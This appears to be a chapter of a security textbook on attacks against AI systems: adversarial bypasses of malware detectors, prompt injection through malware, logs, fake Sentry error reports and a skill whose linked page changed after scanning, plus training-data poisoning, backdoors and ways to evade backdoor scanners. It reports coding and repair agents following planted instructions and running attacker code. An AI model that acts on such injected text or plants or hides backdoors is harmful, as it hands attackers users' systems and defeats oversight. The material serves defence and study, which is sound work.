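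Blocking unapproved apps would not have helped Drift's customers, who had approved it. For them, an up-to-date list of connected apps was most useful once the news broke. Sophos (2025) could quickly tell its customers that it used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce. It also reported that Secureworks, a security company it had bought, had shut down its Drift account and all the connections in April 2025, so by August there was probably nothing of Secureworks' left for the attackers to use. Removing old connections can protect a company from an attack that nobody has predicted.

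How often a company should review its OAuth grants depends partly on how long its logs are kept. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace plans keep records of OAuth activity for only six months by default. If Tidewell reviewed its grants once a year, it might find an app that an employee had connected ten months earlier and be unable to tell what the app had done in its first four months.

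## Cylance and its successors: inputs that mislead security tools

Unlike the attackers who stole tokens from Drift and Context.ai, someone trying to get malware or a phishing email past a security tool often has to mislead a model, because many of these tools now rely on one to identify threats. The attacker produces part of what the model examines, such as the malware, the email, or the log entries left by an intrusion.

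The best-known early case, from July 2019, involved Cylance, which sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Older antivirus software looks for byte patterns from known malware, so a small change to the malware can defeat it. A network trained on many examples can often recognise malware that nobody has catalogued yet.

### How text from a game got malware past Cylance

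Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how researchers at the Sydney security firm found the flaw. They switched on the product's detailed logging, which showed each file's score on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords, scored −852. They then found the scoring component and wrote a small program to call it directly, so they could test as many files as they liked.

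The component reduced each file to 7,000 numbers, called features. Many features depended on the file's strings, runs of readable text such as error messages. Cylance's software looked up each string in a large database, and each match changed some of the features. A separate mechanism could override the network's score for a few dozen families of programs, probably because the network had misclassified them. One of these was the online game Rocket League. Skylight guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept the game, and that the network might now give the game's text too much weight.

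The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program, and added it to the end of the Mimikatz file. The file's score rose from −852 to 999. Keeping only the strings in Cylance's database reduced the added text to 60 kilobytes.

Skylight reports that the method worked on all ten programs in the Center for Internet Security's list of top malware for May 2019. It then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. When it added the text several times, Cylance passed 340 of them (88.54 per cent). Skylight also ran some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

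### Cylance's reply and the fix

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight published it. According to SC Media, the company disputed the term "universal bypass". In a blog post quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, it acknowledged that the model could reach a wrong conclusion "in limited circumstances".

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that the bypass worked in 50 per cent of Cylance's own tests and about 85 per cent of the researchers' tests. It does not explain the difference. Testers who added the text only once would have had less success than Skylight did. But even at 50 per cent, an unskilled attacker could expect to succeed after a few tries.

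On 21 July Cylance automatically sent out a fix that checked files for signs of tampering, let the model detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said it had fully fixed the flaw. But on 7 September Skylight wrote that its method still worked on the home edition. Skylight could not check the business edition, which Cylance said it had fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features for similar tricks, and thought Skylight's approach would probably work on other vendors' products too.

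### The mathematics of adversarial inputs

Let x be the list of features a detector measures in a file, and let f(x) be the detector's verdict. The attacker looks for a small change d such that f(x + d) differs from f(x). If the altered program still does the same thing, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

A detector might multiply each of 1,000 features by a weight, add up the results, and classify the file as harmless if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, so no single feature matters much. An attacker raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.1. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the total, and together they add 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A malicious file that scored −0.6 now scores +0.4 and passes.

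Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). A detector can therefore work well despite the natural variation in a large collection of files and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. If s(x) is the network's score for a file with features x, and d is a small change to those features, then s(x + d) is approximately s(x) + g·d, where g is the gradient, a list of how strongly the score responds to each feature near that file. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient, and one who can only submit files and see their scores can estimate it by trial and error. Skylight needed neither method because it found a group of features with a very large influence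 through the game.

### Why malware is a special case

Someone attacking an image classifier can slightly alter every pixel. A malware author has less freedom, because changing one byte of the program's instructions may stop it from working. Adding content that never runs is safer. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) lists several places in a Windows program file that can hold such content: extended headers, new sections, unused gaps between sections, and the space after the last section, which Skylight used.

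This limits which features an attacker can change, but the changes can be large. Suppose an attacker can raise only 100 of the detector's 1,000 features, all 100 with positive weights. Raising each by 0.1 would move the total by only 0.1, but raising each by 1 would again move it by 1. Changes to a picture usually have to be small so that people don't notice them, whereas hardly anyone looks at the end of a program file. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 malware detectors, therefore includes attacks that range from altering a few bytes to adding megabytes.

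### A cover story for malware

Security teams now also use language models to explain suspicious files and sort alerts, as Tidewell does. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample containing text written to make any AI model ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The text did not work on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. The sample looked unfinished, and its author may only have been experimenting.

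Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, used a subtler approach, close to Skylight's. To each malicious file they added a section that never ran and that falsely described the file as part of a real security product. Security products monitor other programs and resist removal, as malware does, so the description gave an innocent explanation for each suspicious sign. A separate program extracted the file's text and technical details and passed them to a language model, which judged whether the file was malicious.

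Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called 35 of 50 Windows malware samples malicious. Afterwards, it called 30 of those 35 harmless. Simpler cover stories were less effective. Saying that the file was an academic sample changed 40 per cent of the verdicts to harmless, and saying that it belonged to an authorised penetration test changed 51 per cent. The full method also worked on 16 of 40 Linux samples. Many of the Linux samples resembled malware for household devices and fitted the story less well.

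GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 altered Windows files as less than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, but neither model called any of them harmless. These figures may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may have rated some of them only "suspicious" before the changes. A real downgrade would still help an attacker, since analysts usually deal with the most serious alerts first.

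Telling Gemini to distrust any claims inside a file reduced the number of "harmless" verdicts from 29 to 15 in a repeat of the test. Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check a file's digital signature and tell the model whether the claimed origin is genuine. They did not test this, but the proposal is sensible because adding a false description to a file does not give it a valid signature.

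### Logs that the attacker helps to write

A log records what happened on a system and often includes text that outsiders typed. If someone tries to log in to Tidewell's website with a sentence as the username, that sentence may end up in the log that the alert sorter reads. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. They used 120 malicious log entries for each of the 48 combinations of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks.

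Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without defences, planted text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict spoiled 96 per cent of them. The model rarely labelled the attack harmless. More often it omitted or downplayed it, so a check for wrong labels would have missed most of the failures. Across all attacks and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6 per cent without defences to 11.8 per cent with the strongest defence. The log entries were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a real company.

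An agent that repairs systems can do more damage than one that only writes summaries. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that investigate website faults and propose or carry out repairs. The attacker sends faulty requests that leave text in the error log giving a false explanation and a harmful remedy, such as going back to an old version of a program with a known security flaw. A flood of errors then sets off an alert, and the agent investigates. In one run, the agent adopted the false explanation and added the server's exact software version, which the attacker had not supplied. This detail made the bad advice more convincing to anyone reviewing it.

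In all three studies, blunt commands to ignore instructions failed and plausible falsehoods often worked.

| Study | What the model had to do | Success of blunt commands | Success of plausible falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Judge Windows malware (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 35 files | 30 of 35 files |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Label malicious log entries, without defences (GPT-4o mini) | 0% of 120 entries | 68% of 120 entries |
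| Pasquini and colleagues | Diagnose faults and propose repairs (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) | 0% of attempts, on GPT-4o only | 90% of 180 attempts |

Tidewell would learn very little by testing its alert sorter only with the well-known command to ignore previous instructions, because the sorter would probably pass. Filters that look for injected commands have a similar weakness. Pasquini and colleagues got their false diagnoses past three of them, including products from Microsoft and Meta. Their own defence removes outsiders' text from the logs before the agent sees it. In their tests, this stopped the attacks without making the agents worse at their job, because an agent seldom needs a visitor's exact words to repair a fault.

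### Agentjacking

Programmers also use error reports to find faults in their software. Sentry is a popular service that collects these reports from websites and apps. A site includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone can copy this key and use it to submit a false report.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack called "agentjacking". The attacker submits an error report to Sentry, an error-tracking service, with a false "Resolution" section formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a programmer later asks a coding agent to fix the errors listed in Sentry, the agent retrieves the report through a connector, follows the false resolution, and runs the attacker's code on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. The code can then steal cloud keys and GitHub tokens. Like the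 emails that misled Microsoft 365 Copilot, the report is an indirect prompt injection, but the coding agent can run commands.

Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that could be used to submit false error reports. Nobody knows how many of them let a coding agent read those reports, so the figure doesn't show how many an attacker could have broken into. In controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on errors that Tenet had planted. This is stronger evidence, because it includes agents at real organisations, from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company.

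Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports a success rate of 85 per cent across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but does not say whether this is a share of attempts or of targets. Some agents ran the code even after Tenet's researchers had told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Its claim to have found a new class of attack is doubtful, since Pasquini and colleagues had already used false remedies in error logs. Tenet's main contribution was to show that the method worked on coding agents in everyday use.

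According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a filter for harmful content. The filter may block known wordings, but Sentry cannot simply stop accepting reports from strangers' browsers, because its service depends on them. A company can reduce the risk by requiring approval before its coding agent installs or runs anything new, and by keeping valuable keys off the agent's machine.

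### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with altered malware, add that malware to the training data with the correct label, and retrain the model. They usually repeat this many times, because each new version has new weak points.

The 1,000-feature detector shows why this can reduce accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can raise the total score by up to 1, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. To be safe, the detector must give malware a score below −1 rather than just below 0. Training can help by shrinking the weights of features that are only slightly informative, but those features also helped the detector classify unaltered files, so it will make more mistakes on them. In image recognition, where researchers have studied this most, accuracy often falls by several percentage points.

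Cylance's fix involved a similar trade-off, because text from a well-known game is real evidence that a file is harmless unless somebody added it to deceive the detector. Removing such features makes deception harder but can cause more false alarms on legitimate programs. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change that the developers included, so a detector trained on files with added text may still fail when an attacker alters the headers.

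Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size cannot alter the verdict. One design cuts a file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. A few added chunks cannot overturn a clear majority, but an attacker who adds enough harmless-looking chunks may still change the result. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues note that developers cannot freely tune such detectors to a chosen false-alarm rate, because doing so might invalidate the guarantee.

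### Combining several detectors

An ensemble combines several detectors, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one. This helps only if the detectors have different weaknesses. Cylance's product used an ensemble of models, but the game's text still got malware past it.

The rule for combining detectors' verdicts affects both the number of false alarms and how hard the system is to evade. Suppose Tidewell has three independent detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files. If Tidewell blocks every file that any of them flags, the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. With 10,000 harmless files a day, that means 297 false alarms instead of 100. Requiring two detectors to agree would cut false alarms to about three a day, but an attacker would then need to deceive only two detectors instead of all three. Real detectors tend to make some of the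 same mistakes, so combining them usually helps less than this calculation suggests.

Many antivirus products run different kinds of detector in sequence. A check for known byte patterns takes hundredths of a second, a model that examines the file takes a little longer, and running the program in a sandbox to watch its behaviour can take several seconds. To save time, the product sends a file to the next stage only if the earlier one gives no clear result. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built such a system and found that this filtering greatly reduced the computation needed, with only a small loss in detection. It also made the system easier to attack, because malware that the second stage rates as clearly harmless never reaches the sandbox. Tidewell would face the same problem if it let its alert sorter close alerts before a slower check had finished.

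### Model drift and deliberate attack

A detector can also get worse without anyone attacking it. As programming tools, software and malware change, the files it sees gradually become less like its training data, which is called concept drift or model drift. *LAMDA* (2025) found that Android malware detectors trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 did worse on later ones, with a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues tested Windows detectors on files collected five years after the training data and found that most of the neural networks did well only at first. Detectors that used features chosen by experts held up better, both over time and under attack.

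The usual remedy is to have experts label recent files and then retrain the model, which *Trident* (2026) describes as effective but slow and expensive. A company can notice drift by regularly measuring its detector's error rate on recent files. It will usually have some warning, but the decline is not always gradual, as the 2016–17 drop shows.

Tests on ordinary malware can miss a flaw that a deliberate attacker would exploit. Cylance would have produced almost identical results on a collection of ordinary malware on 17 July 2019 and on 19 July. The flaw existed on both dates, but by 19 July the method for exploiting it was public. A high detection rate fairly described how the product handled malware that had not been adapted to evade it, but was a poor guide to how it would handle malware that had. An adversarial test before July could have found the flaw, since Skylight used only the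 product and a game that anyone could buy.

Drift is not always easy to distinguish from attacks on a particular detector, because malware authors constantly adapt to detectors in general, and *Trident* counts this among the causes of drift. The two problems still need separate tests, because retraining on recent malware can correct drift while leaving an exploitable feature in place, and blocking Skylight's strings would not have helped Cylance recognise new malware.

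Results for language models can also become outdated as the models improve. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that blunt commands would hide 92 per cent of malicious log entries, but the commands hid none from the real model.

Tidewell could check its alert sorter for drift by running it every month on a set of recent alerts that its analysts have already judged. To test how well the sorter resists attacks, Tidewell could add false but plausible explanations to the malicious alerts and count how many verdicts change. This second test should cover summaries as well as labels, and Tidewell should repeat it whenever Microsoft changes the model or researchers publish a new attack method.

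## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

The tricks that misled Cylance and the log-reading agents worked on finished models. An attacker can also plant a backdoor before a model is finished, by publishing text that a developer later collects as training data. Language models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can write. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained.

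### How the experiment worked

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). They usually trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, the smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

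The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a model to predict. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A text in which every token had a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model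 size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The larger models were trained on far more clean text but learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents.

### Why a constant number is worse than a constant share

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. If the developer collected ten times as much text, the attacker would have to write 1.5 million documents. If the number of documents needed is constant, the attacker still needs only 250, and the larger collection includes more websites where they could be published. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more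 from each example, which would offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data.

Anthropic reasonably objects to the most alarming reading of this result, on the grounds that the number of documents was seldom an attacker's main obstacle. The attacker also has to get the documents into the developer's dataset, and someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make that page longer.

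That objection is weaker for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when a prompt contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the attack work on more than 80 per cent of triggered prompts, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Suppose Tidewell fine-tuned a model on 100,000 old alerts, and a dishonest contractor had poisoned 100 of them. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the alerts would, on average, see one of the poisoned ones.

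### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish does little harm, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. The main experiment also stopped before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's language to German, then almost removed it by training the model to answer German questions in English. This was an easy test for the defence, because they trained against the behaviour they had planted, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

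Backdoors can exist in somewhat larger models. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a family of models with up to 24 billion parameters that had learned harmless language-switching triggers during their initial training. They examined how such triggers work inside the model, so their work doesn't settle how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model of that size.

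Hu, Hu and colleagues published the most important extension, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in October 2026. They poisoned the web text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to train each model further as an agent that runs commands. The attack was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of symbols. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type in an ordinary request.

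With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, larger models were more vulnerable to the file-path trigger. It worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The rare string worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts in the largest model. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, which is harder to filter out than fake conversations with an agent.

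Hu and colleagues show that a dangerous backdoor may remain after later training on clean data, but not that 250 documents can produce such a backdoor. Their main result used roughly half a million documents, though each was much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. All their models learned from the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

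Larger models did not always retain more of the poison's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues put text favouring one name over another into public web discussions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the resulting bias after fine-tuning, while models ten or twenty times larger kept less than 15 per cent. Unlike a backdoor, a general bias needs no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have more chances to correct it.

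### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by chance. Suppose the trigger is one of a billion equally likely strings, and Tidewell tries a million different ones at random. Its chance of finding the trigger is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would take 500 million tests. Many triggers would be harder to guess. A four-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities.

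Standard ability tests don't reveal a backdoor, because the poisoned model behaves normally on them. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after their first training, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage grows with the poisoned share of the data, ε, roughly as Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and its training. But a backdoor can need so small a share that it causes little general damage.

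The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because part of a trigger sometimes works as well as the whole. It also doesn't apply to triggers such as the company's file path, which a tester might never think to try but the company's own staff could set off on the first day.

### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. Its more general result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.

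Suppose a malicious developer takes an honest classifier, h, and builds another, h*, that checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, h* gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as h. The developer can sign an input by changing it slightly. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find any input on which h and h* differ, so no efficient tester can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

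The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. Someone who could read the program might notice the signature check. For certain simple models, the paper proves that a tester cannot find the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. These models begin with randomly chosen calculations and learn only how to combine the results. The malicious developer uses the prescribed data and training method but secretly rigs the random numbers. This second proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and it does not cover the large language models in use today.

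The theorem is most relevant to rented AI services. Tidewell can only send questions to Copilot, and however many it sent, it could not rule out such a backdoor if Microsoft wanted to hide one. The theorem is much less relevant to outsiders who poison web pages, because they do not build the model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, bases a theorem on that difference. If a model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from labels on poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs full access to the model and inputs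 already known to be triggers or harmless. A company investigating an attack may have those, but one deciding whether to trust a new model usually won't.

### What backdoor scanners can find

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur and tests whether each one makes the output unusually predictable, whether it changes the output sharply, and whether the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

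Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines a suspect model without running it. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original and looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the model unusually sensitive. It uses several clean fine-tuned versions as a baseline for normal changes. Khilar also summarises earlier classifiers that inspect adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model to fine-tune it with fewer computing resources.

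| Scanner | What the tester needs | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, and most of 6 that produced insecure code; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Found a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; no false alarms on 6 clean models |
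| Adapter classifiers | In one study, 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model | Separated clean from poisoned perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance |

The Microsoft figures come from AI News (2026), which also reports that the scanner did better than BAIT and ICLScan, two scanners from 2025. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, ICLScan works only if the harmful behaviour is known in advance. A detection rate of 88 per cent is useful, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in eighteen. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their tests don't show whether the scanner would find one learned from web pages during a model's initial training.

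Less obvious triggers may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took 512 samples from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the trigger. This tested waiting for a model to leak its trigger, rather than Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that relying on leaks is risky.

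Attackers can also train against a scanner they know about. When Khilar penalised the model during poisoning for leaving the pattern the scanner looks for, the scanner found none of eight triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar's models were also small, with well under a billion parameters in the main tests. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even weaker if the attacker could have read about the scanner.

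### Model files that run code when loaded

A backdoor in the weights changes what a model writes or does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malware in a model's files, which can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the model. This malware doesn't need a trigger or even a working model. Researchers planted all the backdoors described above, but malicious model files have turned up in public.

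Many involve pickle, a common Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other code, so opening the file can run that code.

The security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle-based models on Hugging Face, a public library that hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026. Hugging Face had not marked either as unsafe. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the files opened a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a remote command line on the victim's machine. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* explains that the attackers evaded the library's scanner by using an unusual compression format and deliberately damaging the files. Such damage need not stop the malware, because Python runs a pickle's instructions in order and can reach the malicious ones before the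 broken part. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face with two partners, avoids the problem by storing the weights as plain numbers with a description of their layout. Checkmarx, a security company, recommends it for this reason. The format does not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor also consists of ordinary numbers. Some models also come with program files they need to work, and a safe format for the weights does not make those files safe.

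Software that still accepts older formats remains exposed. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (July 2026) disclosed that a malicious model file could run code through a widely used library for image models. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixed the flaw.

### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a model to show that nobody has altered it since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that works with any model format. The tool computes a fingerprint of the model's files and signs it. The user's copy computes the fingerprint again, then checks the signature and the identity of the signer. The check fails if somebody has broken into the developer's account on a public model library and replaced the model.

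A successful signature check proves that a model's files match what the signer signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes too far in presenting it as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned text would sign the backdoor too. A signed pickle file can still run malware. An attacker who controls the release process may also be able to get a valid signature, as in the second LiteLLM compromise, when the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0. Users also have to know which signer to expect, since an attacker can sign a model under his own name.

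Users could check more if the developer supplied signed records of how it made the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes protecting such records against tampering. If the model came with a signed list of its training datasets, Tidewell could check whether any of them was later found to contain poisoned data, though the signature would not guarantee that the list was complete or accurate.

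If Tidewell wanted to replace the model in its alert sorter with one from a public library, it could insist on Safetensors, refuse models that need their own program files, check the signature and run a backdoor scanner. It should repeat these steps for each new version, because the same trusted developer may have trained it on different data. The danger can also grow after the review, even if the model doesn't change. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the agent fetches a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker can replace that program at any time. They consider controlling what the agent may run the most practical defence, and it works without anyone knowing the trigger. An alert sorter doesn't need to download programs, so Tidewell can block such downloads entirely.

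## An agent skill that changed after it was scanned

In Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiment, the agent fetched a program that the attacker could replace after any review. In spring 2026, the security firm AIR exploited a similar gap with a skill that thousands of people installed.

The skill, called brand-landingpage, was for people with little design experience who needed a web page for a product. An agent that loaded it would ask about the brand, then generate the page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News, every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR then rewrote a web page that the skill relied on and, by its own account, reached about 26,000 agents. AIR published the experiment in June.

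### How AIR spread the skill

To use Stitch, an agent needs its SDK, a library that lets other programs call the service. The skill's files gave the address of a documentation page instead of explaining how to install the SDK. The page was on a site that looked like Stitch's but belonged to AIR. The instructions in *Brand Landing Page Designer*, the Remote OpenClaw directory's copy of the skill, told the agent to treat the page as "the ground truth", because the SDK was new and still changing, and to handle the installation itself without bothering the user.

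AIR first published its skill on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, where it attracted little interest. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists 64 installs for that copy and two GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that many people treat as a sign of quality. AIR then opened a pull request to add the skill to a collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars. The collection's maintainers accepted it a few days later, and after that the skill appeared with the collection's stars. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

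Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR added an instruction to the documentation page to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which the firm used to count the agents it had reached.

Nobody has confirmed AIR's count, and AIR had a commercial interest in the result. It offers companies a marketplace of add-ons it has vetted, which competes with the public registries its experiment made look bad. skills.sh lists 27,500 installs for the copy in the popular collection, so a figure in the tens of thousands is believable. But one person can install a skill several times, and an agent that never used the skill after the change would have sent AIR nothing, so AIR's count should be well below the registry's unless many people got the skill elsewhere. AIR also says it could have taken full control of every agent, but that would have depended on what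 each owner allowed the agent to do.

### Time of check to time of use

Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". In the classic version, a program checks that a file is safe, but an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it, so the program opens a file it never checked. The attacker usually has a fraction of a second to make the swap. AIR could take as long as it liked, because the scanners checked only once and agents kept fetching the page.

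| Date in 2026 | Event | Skill's files | Outside page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | The first copy appears on skills.sh and passes a scan | Harmless | Genuine Stitch documentation |
| 2 May | The copy in the popular collection appears and passes a scan | Harmless | Genuine Stitch documentation |
| Later (AIR's date is not public) | AIR rewrites the page, and agents begin to run the script | Unchanged | Instruction to run AIR's script |
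| June | AIR publishes the experiment | Unchanged | Not known |
| December | Another registry still shows the skill as passed | Unchanged | Not known |

No scan in April could have found the script, because it was not there yet. But a careful reviewer could have noticed that the documentation was not on Google's site. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), the record of the first scan, notes that the skill sends agents to an outside page to install software, but describes AIR's site as the vendor's own and the installation as standard. Gen Agent Trust Hub also rated the second copy safe. The Hacker News attributes the failure to scanners examining only the files in the package. The page's contents were outside the package, but the link to the page was in the files, and this scanner misidentified the site's owner.

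Other scanners could have flagged the skill. Snyk (2026) has a rule for outside pages that control what an agent does, and on 24 April it rated a different design skill medium risk for that reason. But Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, the registry entry in the last row of the table, lists no Snyk findings for AIR's skill. In a separate quality review, Tessl gave the skill full marks for how readily an agent could act on it and cited the "ground truth" line as a good reason for leaving out technical details.

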